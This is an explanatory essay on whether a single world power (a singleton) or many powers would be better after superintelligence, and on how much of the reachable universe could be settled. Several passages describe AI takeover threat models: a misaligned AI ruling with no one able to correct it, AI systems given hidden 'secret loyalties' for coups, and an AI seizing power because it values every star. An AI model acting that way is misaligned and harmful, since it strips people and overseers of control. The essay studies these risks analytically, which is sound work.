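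Even a small yearly risk of unification will eventually end a divided world if the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1 per cent but shrinks by a fiftieth every year, the world has about a 61 per cent chance of staying divided for ever. Lasting division therefore depends less on how balanced the powers are at the start than on whether the risk keeps falling.

The risk of one power or coalition taking over is most likely to shrink if technology levels off, because each new discovery gives someone another chance to get ahead. Until then, the powers need defences that survive surprises, and enough knowledge of one another's projects to respond before a lead becomes decisive. They also need to be numerous or independent enough that no coalition expects to conquer the rest and then hold together. Rapid, secret progress combined with an advantage for whoever attacks first would make a multipolar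 world very fragile, even if every power began with the same AI.

A lasting balance between the powers would not keep people in charge of them. Two states could deter each other for centuries while their citizens gradually lost their income, their votes and any way to object. To keep their influence, people would have to own enough of the new capital, or have enough control over the machines that enforce the law, before their labour stopped being needed.

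## Would a singleton be better or worse than many powers?

If a divided world may not last, people could try to prolong it or to end it early on terms they like. The wiser choice depends on what a single power would do for them and, above all, on who would control it.

### What one power could do

A singleton would have no rival to arm against, so it could end arms races, which Bostrom points out are costly even when they don't lead to war. It could also prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space and stop competition from eroding what people value. If one state or person seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage and keep most of the world's wealth, a singleton that people had set up beforehand could share that wealth more equally.

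Safety rules have a similar problem, because whoever obeys them may lose business to whoever doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of laws against mistreating artificial minds. A country with such laws would pay more for its digital workers than its competitors, and might come under pressure to repeal the laws. A single authority could apply the same laws everywhere.

The most alarming reason to want a singleton comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

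Suppose anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other scientists would have found the method too. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police would need about a 99.9987 per cent chance of stopping each one.

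The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't watch their citizens closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
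- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

In a world of many powers, ordinary motives could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A new weapon might give a large advantage to whoever struck first, or a profitable activity might do a little damage each time until the total became ruinous. Bostrom also imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear of a German bomb. A world authority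 with no enemies could have waited, and could likewise wait for proof that a new AI was safe.

Bostrom sees only limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives. Even halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few users of a very destructive technology would be enough. General protection would require extremely effective policing inside every country, and an authority that could make every country provide it. He describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour and officers step in. At about $140 a person each year, watching everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

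He claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He also says it supports a fairly narrow kind of power, enough to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation. But he accepts that a superpower dominant enough to impose order in an emergency would serve the purpose. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer a fair authority to a conqueror. And an authority that could look into every home and overrule every state would be close to a singleton, however narrow its official duties.

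### What the world would lose

If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. In a divided world, a badly run country may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Its people may emigrate, adopt inventions from abroad, or rebel when they see how much better others live. Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Its rulers might never allow the experiments that would show a better way to live.

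The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such pressures helped end the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. In extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died, and that Hitler's regime lost a war. He argues that a totalitarian state lasts only if each ruler's successors still believe in it, but the state has to expose possible successors to foreign influences that weaken their faith in order to keep up with freer rivals. A world government would have no such rivals. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are movement towards world government, in politics, and anything that helps solve the problem of succession, in technology.

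Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. In another extract, on Econlib (2008), he warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating such a government. That is close to the opposite of Bostrom's conclusion, and they disagree mainly about how large the other dangers are. Of all the threats in the book that contained Caplan's chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause.

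Three regimes are a small sample, and Caplan's 5 per cent is a guess from before modern AI. But his point about correction matters even if tyranny is fairly rare. Suppose each well-governed country has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and each tyranny has a 4 per cent chance each year of ending. In the long run, about a fifth of countries would be tyrannies. A singleton with the same 1 per cent annual risk and no chance of recovery would have a 63 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century, and over 99 per cent within five centuries.

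A divided world can also suffer a disaster from which it never recovers. If its yearly risk of destroying itself is 0.1 per cent, the risk is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Suppose a singleton would remove that risk but might be a permanent tyranny from the start, which would be as bad as destruction. Over a century, the singleton is the better choice only if the chance of tyranny is below about 10 per cent. Over a thousand years, that threshold rises to 63 per cent.

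This seems to favour a singleton for anyone who takes the long view, but people need not choose at once. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, ten more years of division would add only about one percentage point of risk. Waiting would be worth that if it raised the chance of a good singleton by more. The case for waiting is much weaker during an AI race, when the yearly risk could be far higher and somebody worse might win in the meantime.

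### How AI could make a regime permanent

Lock-in occurs when some values or institutions become practically impossible to change for a very long time. Human institutions change because founders die, later generations read the old texts differently, and officials stop believing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that human-level AI could remove these causes of change, and that an institution run by AI could competently pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

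They start from the fact that digital information can be copied exactly. A regime could preserve its founding aims in a working AI that understood them, and officials could consult it about cases the founders never imagined. The regime could also keep many copies and compare them. If each of nine copies had a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors were independent, a majority would be corrupted only about once in 82 million checks. A flaw in the original, however, would survive every comparison. AI police that never aged or changed their minds could deal with rebels. The regime would never need a successor, which would solve Caplan's problem of succession.

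The regime would still have to be stronger than any opponent, so lock-in on this scale requires a singleton or an agreement among all the major powers. Finnveden et al. describe what technology would allow but do not say that anyone will choose it.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. He worries about permanent rule even by well-meaning people, because every past generation has held some moral views that later ones found appalling. A world government with good intentions in 1700, for example, might have made slavery permanent.

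A world divided among many powers can also get locked into a bad state. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* discusses Ord's idea of an "enforced" dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else. Ord also describes dystopias that nobody wants, where competition keeps everyone in a bad situation that they can't leave on their own. A singleton could free people from such a trap if its rulers wanted to.

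### Who or what would rule

Most arguments about singletons go wrong by treating them as one kind of thing. The chance of correcting mistakes varies enormously with the ruler.

| Ruler | Most likely route to power | Who could correct its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | A hurried race in which people lose control | Nobody |
| Dictator or small group | A seizure of power with obedient AI | Only the rulers |
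| One state | Winning a race or outgrowing the others | Its own citizens, if they keep their power |
| Coalition | A treaty or joint project | The members, while none can dominate the rest |
| Constitutional world order | Agreement, or a gift from the winner | Voters, courts and assemblies everywhere |

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It would end wars between people, but if it had no use for people, it could harm them without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity's position to that of ants whose hill is in the way of a hydroelectric project.

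*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* offers a more hopeful view, using a simple model to argue that a greedy AI would often not take everything. If several AIs ruled different places, people could flee the worst one, and competition would restrain them all. An AI that ruled alone would have an "encompassing interest" in what people produce, so it would tax them as a sensible autocrat does and leave them enough to keep working.

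The model gives people a reason to prefer several misaligned AIs to one, but that reason depends on human work being worth taxing. A superintelligence with robots probably wouldn't need human workers the way past autocrats needed peasants. If machines could do a person's job for $2,000 a year, and the land and energy that keep that person alive could be put to other uses worth $3,000 a year, the AI would gain by taking the land and energy.

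### A small group in control

A dictator with obedient AI would at least be human and might want other people to live well, but nothing would guarantee that. AI could also make seizing power much easier. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them, or at least to stand aside. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, would-be rulers would need far fewer accomplices.

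The study describes three dangers. Leaders might openly build AI that is loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone might give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which could persist when governments and armies come to depend on those systems. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outplan everyone else. The group could be inside a company or a government, even in a democracy.

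Davidson, who co-wrote the coup study, warns in the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that an intelligence explosion could compress decades of technological development into a few years, and that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up. *Here Are The Pathways*, which builds on the coup study, lists audits for secret loyalties among the possible defences and adds that hardly anyone is working on the problem. Giving several independent bodies access to the best AI would also help, because no single group could then rely on being the only one with it.

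The people who build AI have worried about this for years. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued against a structure for the organisation that would have let fellow co-founder Elon Musk "become a dictator" if he chose to, according to an article by the political economist Andy Hall in Reason (2026).

If one country already dominated the world, a coup would need to succeed only there. Aschenbrenner saw the American lead as a defence against lasting totalitarian rule, but Rendall and his co-writers note that it could instead empower dictators at home.

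### One state or several

If a democratic state came to dominate the world, most people would live under a government they could not vote out, though the state might keep its elections and courts at home. Even its own citizens might lose their influence over it once it no longer needed their work.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that a democracy would also give up its main strength by centralising AI, because the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation. It recommends that democracies spread AI widely, since an authoritarian government can't copy a pluralist system without losing control, but it makes an exception for abilities that could help someone create a pathogen. If Bostrom's urn holds many dangerous abilities, such exceptions may grow until little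 pluralism is left.

A coalition would represent more people from the start than a single government would, and each member could object to abuses by the others. But the members might agree to exploit everyone outside, and one of them might later overpower its partners. The coalition protects its members only while each has some independent strength, such as its own access to the AI and the chips that run it.

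### A constitution for the whole world

Constitutions are meant to deter abuses of power. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Hall cites Polybius, a Greek scholar of the second century BC. Polybius thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and popular assemblies could each check the others, so Rome did not have to depend on the virtue of its rulers.

In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), the political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply this republican tradition to superintelligence, which they write would have powers people have usually ascribed to gods. Deudney's earlier book *Bounding Power* (2007) explains why a republic might suit a world with terrible weapons. People need protection from anarchy, where nobody restrains their enemies, and from hierarchy, where nobody restrains their ruler. A constitution with divided powers is meant to protect them from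 both.

AI companies have begun to write documents they call constitutions for their own models. The rules may be admirable, but the company that wrote them can change them. Hall calls this practice enlightened absolutism, after the eighteenth-century monarchs who reformed their countries but answered to nobody.

Requiring more bodies to agree before a superintelligence acts lowers the risk of tyranny but raises the risk of deadlock. Suppose three independent bodies control the AI that enforces world law, and each has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. If any two can give it orders, the chance that corrupt bodies control it is 2.8 per cent. If all three must agree, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one corrupt body can block every order. A world might choose the looser rule if it wanted quick protection from black balls (technologies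 that by default destroy the civilization that invents them), or the stricter rule if it feared tyranny.

The three bodies would also have to understand the AI's reasons. A court can overrule a minister partly because judges can follow the minister's reasons. If no judge could follow the AI's, the court might need its own AI advisers, built by different people so that they did not all share the same mistake.

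Readers of Caplan's 2005 post argued over whether a world constitution would hold. One pointed out that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Another replied that a would-be despot would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers, because there would be no foreign enemy. Both points seem right, but the first seems stronger, because a despot could invent an enemy at home and his subjects would still have no other country to escape to.

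### Should people ever let AI decide?

A superintelligence that shared human values might govern better than any of these arrangements. In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let one do so. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

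Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

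Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but less clear for a whole government. If AI sets interest rates, assigns police and drafts laws, each job may look like a task, but together they amount to governing. A better test may be whether people can still take the power back. Voters who let an AI run the railways can change their minds, but not if the AI controls the army and every other means of making it obey. People might also stop using a formal right to overrule the AI if overruling it nearly always turned out badly.

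"Keeping humans in charge" also doesn't specify which humans. A dictator with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would fit that description. Most people might be better off under a benevolent machine than under that dictator, but they would need to be sure it was benevolent, because a mistake could be permanent.

### Can anyone get to a good one?

The fastest routes to a singleton make the worst kinds of singleton more likely. A race rewards speed, secrecy and a short chain of command, which raises the chance of a misaligned AI or rule by a small group. Using force against opponents who still have significant power could also start the catastrophe that a singleton is supposed to prevent. Bostrom adds that trying to stop a singleton from forming is sometimes risky and takes a lot of resources.

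A coalition or a constitutional order would probably have to come from negotiation, and the Baruch Plan showed how hard that is when one side is ahead. Rivals who can't tell which of them will win have more reason to agree. Two equal rivals who each had an even chance of ruling the world or losing everything would both prefer a guaranteed half, unless they cared nothing about risk. Once one of them is clearly winning, it has less to gain from sharing. MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, which would be easiest to agree on while the outcome is still in doubt.

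Bostrom and his co-writers mention a compromise in which some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage but uses it only if the world is about to destroy itself. Other powers could keep their independence until then. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom likewise considers building a worldwide surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because there might be no time to build one after somebody invented a technology that would destroy civilization by default. He also quotes a warning that such a system could be too powerful a tool if the wrong people got hold of it.

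The holder of an emergency power like this would decide what counted as an emergency. A democratic state might write limits into law, let other countries inspect its AI and require their consent before it acted. Those promises would be most reliable if other countries could still punish a breach, so those countries would have to secure the promises before the state's advantage became decisive.

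## What could a singleton do with the reachable universe?

A singleton could send machines to other stars, and eventually to other galaxies. The matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use this way is called its cosmic endowment.

### The sustainability threshold

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of abilities exceeds the threshold if a patient system that took care to avoid its own destruction could use them to settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, as long as it faced no intelligent opponents. "Wise" here means only patient and careful about survival, so an AI that wanted to turn every star into paperclips could be wise.

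The threshold is low because the system can use its existing abilities to acquire those it lacks. Eventually it could build von Neumann probes, machines that travel to another star and make copies of themselves from the material there. A single probe could start the process. Bostrom thinks error-correcting code and repeated proofreading could keep the probes' instructions from changing, so they would still carry their maker's values when they reached the last galaxy.

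Bostrom argues that humanity passed this threshold long ago. Nobody can build a von Neumann probe today, but a united and patient humanity could postpone dangerous inventions, such as machine intelligence, while it improved its education and decision-making. It could take its time because natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species. If the chance of a natural disaster wiping us out were 1 in 10,000 each century, 10,000 years of preparation would carry a risk of only about 1 per cent.

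Bostrom suggests that even people 20,000 years ago, who had stone axes, may have been above the threshold. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader objected that without writing and the rest of modern culture, these people's abilities were closer to a chimpanzee's than to ours. Another asked whether humans hadn't already spread over the whole planet by then, which chimpanzees never did. Bostrom concedes that nobody could have formed a singleton at that time.

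The argument depends on there being no opponents. A system on its own needs only enough ability to overcome natural obstacles, and it can take as long as it likes. If it has rivals, it must also keep up with them, because they might destroy its probes, claim the best stars first, or frighten it into using a technology before it understands the dangers. Bostrom writes that humanity is separated from the wise singleton's future "merely" by being neither a singleton nor wise. Both gaps are very large, and the low capability threshold doesn't make either easier to close.

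### How large is the endowment?

Bostrom measures the endowment by how much computing it could support, because he thinks computers could run conscious minds. His estimate has six steps.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stars that probes could reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light | 2 × 10^20 |
| Power collected from each star | 10^26 watts |
| Computer operations per second from each star | 10^47 |
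| Operations per second from all the stars | 10^67 |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10^18 seconds |
| Total operations | 10^85 |

The speed of the probes matters because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. At half the speed of light, the probes could reach only 6 × 10^18 stars.

A civilisation would collect the power by surrounding each star with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described it in 1960. The number of operations then follows from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing one bit of information, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a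 second.

Bostrom converts operations into lives by assuming that simulating a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second. A century lasts about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so a hundred-year life would take roughly 10^27 operations. The endowment could therefore support at least 10^58 such lives. These estimates are rounded to a power of ten, so a factor of two or three is not significant.

Without digital minds, the number is much smaller. If a tenth of the stars had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, about 10^35 people could live for a century each. Bostrom's estimate rises to 10^43 if people live in O'Neill cylinders (large rotating space habitats) instead of on planets. A population of a billion that stayed on Earth for a billion years would total 10^16 century-long lives.

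Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* instead assumes 4 × 10^20 stars, only 10^42 operations a second from each, and 10^16 operations a second for a human brain, though it expresses doubt that this last figure is enough to simulate a brain faithfully. If the stars shone for as long as Bostrom assumes, these inputs would give about 10^55 lives. That is roughly a thousand times fewer than Bostrom's figure, which is close for an estimate of this kind.

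The true total could be much larger. The energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to the temperature, so computers at 3 kelvin could do a hundred times as much with the same power. Bostrom also mentions reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. But these estimates depend on current physics, and *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) warns that a change in our understanding of cosmology could alter them dramatically.

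### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that the resources of one solar system would be enough to reach billions of galaxies. They rely on technologies that do not exist yet but break no known law of physics. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform.

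Armstrong and Sandberg's first step is to take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors, which send back more power. They allow five years to turn each batch of material into working collectors, and assume that half the planet is suitable. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

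The swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a replicator, the part that copies itself on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg guess that the replicator could weigh 30 grams, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. Most of the probe's mass is fuel for slowing down at its destination. The fuel needed rises steeply with speed. A fission rocket that could stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each kind of rocket to a speed it can manage.

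| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times show how long the Sun's whole output would take to power the launches, if the collectors were one-third efficient and the launchers one-half. The last column uses a 500-tonne replicator based on a cautious design from 1980. Even 11,400 years is very short compared with a journey of billions of years. (Bostrom's star counts match these galaxy counts if an average galaxy has about 50 billion stars.)

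Armstrong and Sandberg say that their weakest assumptions concern rocket efficiency and dust. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a speck of dust weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit like a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must set out for each of the farthest galaxies if one is to arrive, and round this up to 40. The number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dangerous dust would raise it from 31 to about 31^10, or hundreds of trillions. They accept that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic, although better shielding might help.

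The calculation suggests that intergalactic settlement is physically possible, but it does not show that anyone could build the machines. If the project worked only within the Milky Way, a singleton would still have a few hundred billion stars.

### What does a century of delay cost?

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) works out which parts of the universe we can observe and which we can affect. The expansion of space will prevent us from ever affecting about 95 per cent of the galaxies we can see today. The part we can still affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, with at least 10^21 stars. This is more than Bostrom's total, partly because Ord includes everything a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach.

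Ord (2020) points out in *The Precipice* that only about one part in five billion of these galaxies moves out of reach each year, or roughly four galaxies out of 20 billion. A century's delay would put one part in 50 million out of reach, which gives little reason to hurry.

The absolute loss is still huge. If the endowment could support 10^58 lives, one part in five billion is 2 × 10^48 lives a year. Bostrom drew attention to this kind of loss in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). But he argued that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should care far more about making sure that people eventually settle the universe at all than about developing technology as fast as possible. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers now use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, or expanding badly, instead of the loss from delay.

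A delay of T years loses about T/(5 × 10^9) of the endowment, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than that fraction. For a century's delay, the reduction need only exceed 0.000002 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years. The starlight that goes unused in the meantime adds little to the loss, since a star that shines for 10^18 seconds emits only about one part in 32 billion of its lifetime output each year.

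People alive today have more reason to care about speed. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing, so those who care mainly about their own or their family's survival may want it to arrive in time. After a century's pause, the medicine would come too late for almost everyone now living. They could reasonably accept some risk to avoid that delay, even though the same risk would look reckless to someone thinking about the next billion years.

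Only a power without rivals, or a group of powers that trusted one another to wait, could choose to pause before claiming the stars. A government that expected a competitor to claim them first would weigh the risk of hurrying against the possibility of losing nearly all of its share.

### A race for the Sun

If several powers survived the arrival of superintelligence, they might compete first for the Sun's energy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the collecting area grows from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10^16 in roughly 36 years, including five years to put the last collectors in place. The area doubles about 55 times, or once every eight months on average.

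At this rate, a rival that started four years late would be six doublings behind and would need 64 times as much initial equipment to catch up. If both swarms kept doubling until they had claimed all the sunlight, the leader would have about 98 per cent of it. A one-year lead would give it 74 per cent, and a one-month lead 52 per cent. The latecomer could not close the gap afterwards just by building better collectors, because all the sunlight would already be claimed. Davidson suggested that an economic leader could make a temporary advantage permanent in this sort of way, by claiming resources in space.

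The leader might also hide its work for some time. Thin mirrors are hard to see from a distance, and the early stages could pass for an ordinary asteroid mine.

But rivals with the same self-copying machines would have little reason to wait four years, or even one. They would already be using the machines on Earth, where falling behind would be just as dangerous, and that contest might be over before anyone had a large swarm. The project would also be hard to hide, because today's space industry is far from able to build a self-sufficient factory in deep space, and getting there would take an enormous, visible effort. Even with a swarm's energy, an owner who had only human-level AI might still have a lot to fear from a superintelligence on Earth.

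Even the leader's claim to the sunlight might not be secure, because a latecomer could put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade the leader's. The leader might then build closer still, until one of them reached an orbit too hot for its materials. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) explains that collecting light in all directions requires belts of collectors moving at very different velocities, and that only a limited number of belts can fit without crossing. Two hostile owners could also wreck each other's swarms, then, just by failing to coordinate.

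A head start in the solar system is therefore decisive only if it lasts for several doublings and the leader can defend what it builds. This is most likely if one power already has much better AI than the others, and that power may not need the Sun's energy to dominate them.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Beyond the solar system, a small head start matters less than speed. If we ignore the expansion of space, a probe travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light takes 1.25 billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light years away. A probe at 99 per cent takes 1.01 billion years, so it could leave 240 million years later and arrive at about the same time. But it needs about nine times as much launch energy per kilogram. Rivals would have a reason to keep using more energy to go faster, although the extra speed would not make the galaxy more valuable.

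Robin Hanson described where this could lead in his 1998 paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. Settlers at the frontier can save their local resources or spend them on sending out more ships, sooner and faster. Those who spend more reach the next unclaimed stars first, and their descendants inherit the habit. After many generations, the frontier belongs to settlers who use up whatever they find to keep moving, even if nobody wanted this outcome.

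Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson assumes short hops from star to star, as in human migrations on Earth. If probes can travel straight to distant galaxies, two or three stages are enough to reach every star, which leaves little time for such habits to evolve. Suppose wasteful settlers begin with 1 per cent of the colonies, and each of their colonies founds 10 per cent more new ones than a thrifty colony does. They would have 1.2 per cent of the newest colonies after two generations and over 99 per cent after a hundred.

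This is a good reply if one power launches all the probes, because it can instruct them to conserve resources and those instructions would hardly have time to change. The reply is less reassuring if rivals launch them, since each could choose the wasteful strategy from the start for fear that others would arrive first.

A treaty could remove this reason for haste by dividing the stars in advance. If ten billion people split the 10^21 stars in Ord's estimate equally, each would get 100 billion, about as many as a large galaxy contains. Someone who wanted a long and comfortable life would hardly notice the difference between having one galaxy and having a billion galaxies. Bostrom and colleagues similarly argue that if a state became rich enough, it could provide everybody in the world with an excellent life by giving away 0.1 per cent of its income, so the important thing would be that it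 gave something.

A power that valued each extra star as much as the last would lose much more by sharing, since half the stars would be worth only half as much to it. It would agree to share only if fighting for all of them looked worse. The same attitude to risk might lead an AI to attempt a takeover when a human government would not.

The distances that would protect a rebellion around another star would also make a treaty hard to enforce, since news of a violation in the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to reach Earth. The parties would have to build the treaty into their probes and inspect one another's before launch. They could also send jointly designed guardians to every galaxy.

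A singleton would have the same problem with its own settlers. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dissident group could escape for ever by heading for the edge of the reachable universe at nearly the speed of light. A ruler could best prevent this by getting there first with hidden "police probes" that stopped anyone else from settling. So a ruler could have a reason to occupy the whole reachable universe even if it had no use for the stars. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe would cut a singleton's settlements off from one another, and only the instructions they had carried would hold them to a common policy.

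### Other civilisations

Bostrom's estimate assumes that nobody else will claim the stars first. If humans could cross between galaxies this easily, older civilisations could have done it too. By Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation, a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, with a start five billion years ago, the number rises to 388 million. We see no sign of any such civilisation, which makes Bostrom's assumption look more plausible but also more puzzling.

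One explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case the endowment may be ours alone. Another is that civilisations usually destroy themselves before expanding, which would make humanity's prospects worse. An older civilisation may also have filled the region long ago with quiet probes, which Armstrong and Sandberg think would be easy to hide. If such probes exist and would stop us from expanding, we do face an intelligent opponent, and we can infer little about humanity's future from Bostrom's threshold.

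Hanson's more recent "grabby aliens" hypothesis explains the empty sky differently. Grabby civilisations expand fast and visibly change the regions they occupy. A species like ours can't arise in a region they have already taken, so we would find ourselves somewhere they have not reached. If they travel at close to the speed of light, the first light from their expansion arrives only shortly before they do. On this view, our descendants would eventually meet neighbours on every side, and would get a much smaller share of the universe than cosmic expansion alone would allow.

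Neighbouring civilisations would make us lose more by delaying, but not enough to justify recklessness. Suppose we would otherwise meet them a billion light years from here, with both sides expanding at nearly the speed of light. Each year we waited would move the border about half a light year towards us, and we would lose about one part in 700 million of our share. Waiting a century would lose us about one part in 7 million, which is still tiny compared with a one-percentage-point change in the risk of catastrophe.

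Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses the term "cosmic host" for one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the owners of a computer simulation in which we live, or gods. He thinks there probably is a cosmic host, since one could exist in several independent ways.

The host might have norms about how newcomers should behave, and Bostrom thinks we would have both moral and practical reasons to respect them. An AI that tried to seize as much of the universe as possible might violate those norms. He therefore recommends humility, and building a superintelligence that would be a good "cosmic citizen". Even a singleton that controlled everything within Earth's reach could be a very junior member of a larger society.

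This advice is hard to apply, because if the host lives beyond the observable universe, we can't ask what it wants. Bostrom suggests keeping open the option of using resources morally until we know more. That is another reason for a singleton not to commit all its galaxies to one purpose at the beginning, and holding some back would be sensible even if there were no host.

### Should numbers this large decide anything?

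The figure of 10^58 lives depends on digital minds being conscious and on each century of their experience counting as much as a human life. If they are not conscious, the best figure is Bostrom's 10^43 for people in space habitats, or 10^35 for people on planets. Digital lives might also be hard to count, because a single mind could live for a billion years, merge with others or make a thousand identical copies of itself.

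The value of such a future also depends on how good the lives in it are. Bostrom assumes they would be happy, and he stresses the importance of making sure that they are. A cruel singleton with the same stars could create suffering on the same scale, while one that cared only about paperclips might leave the universe without anybody in it. Some people also do not think that creating a happy person is good in the way that helping an existing person is, so they do not see an empty galaxy as a loss to anyone.

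A large enough potential gain, even a very unlikely one, can also outweigh every other consideration. Suppose an action had a 1 in 10^40 chance of securing 10^58 lives. Its expected value would be 10^18 lives, far more than have ever been lived. Anyone who simply multiplied probabilities by values would prefer this action to saving everyone on Earth for certain, even though nobody could have evidence good enough to tell a chance of 1 in 10^40 from zero. A singleton that reasoned this way might sacrifice its own citizens for a speculative gain.

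One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many risks that are each below it can add up to a serious one. Another is to cap how valuable any outcome can be, but then saving another billion people would count for almost nothing near the cap.

Our actions now may also have no predictable effect on distant galaxies. Someone in the year 1000 who learned what the world would be like in 2000 would have had little idea how to improve it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our situation could be different if a more stable social order, or more reliable ways of making commitments, allowed the effects of today's decisions to last. Such lock-in would make the far future easier to influence, but it would also make our mistakes last.

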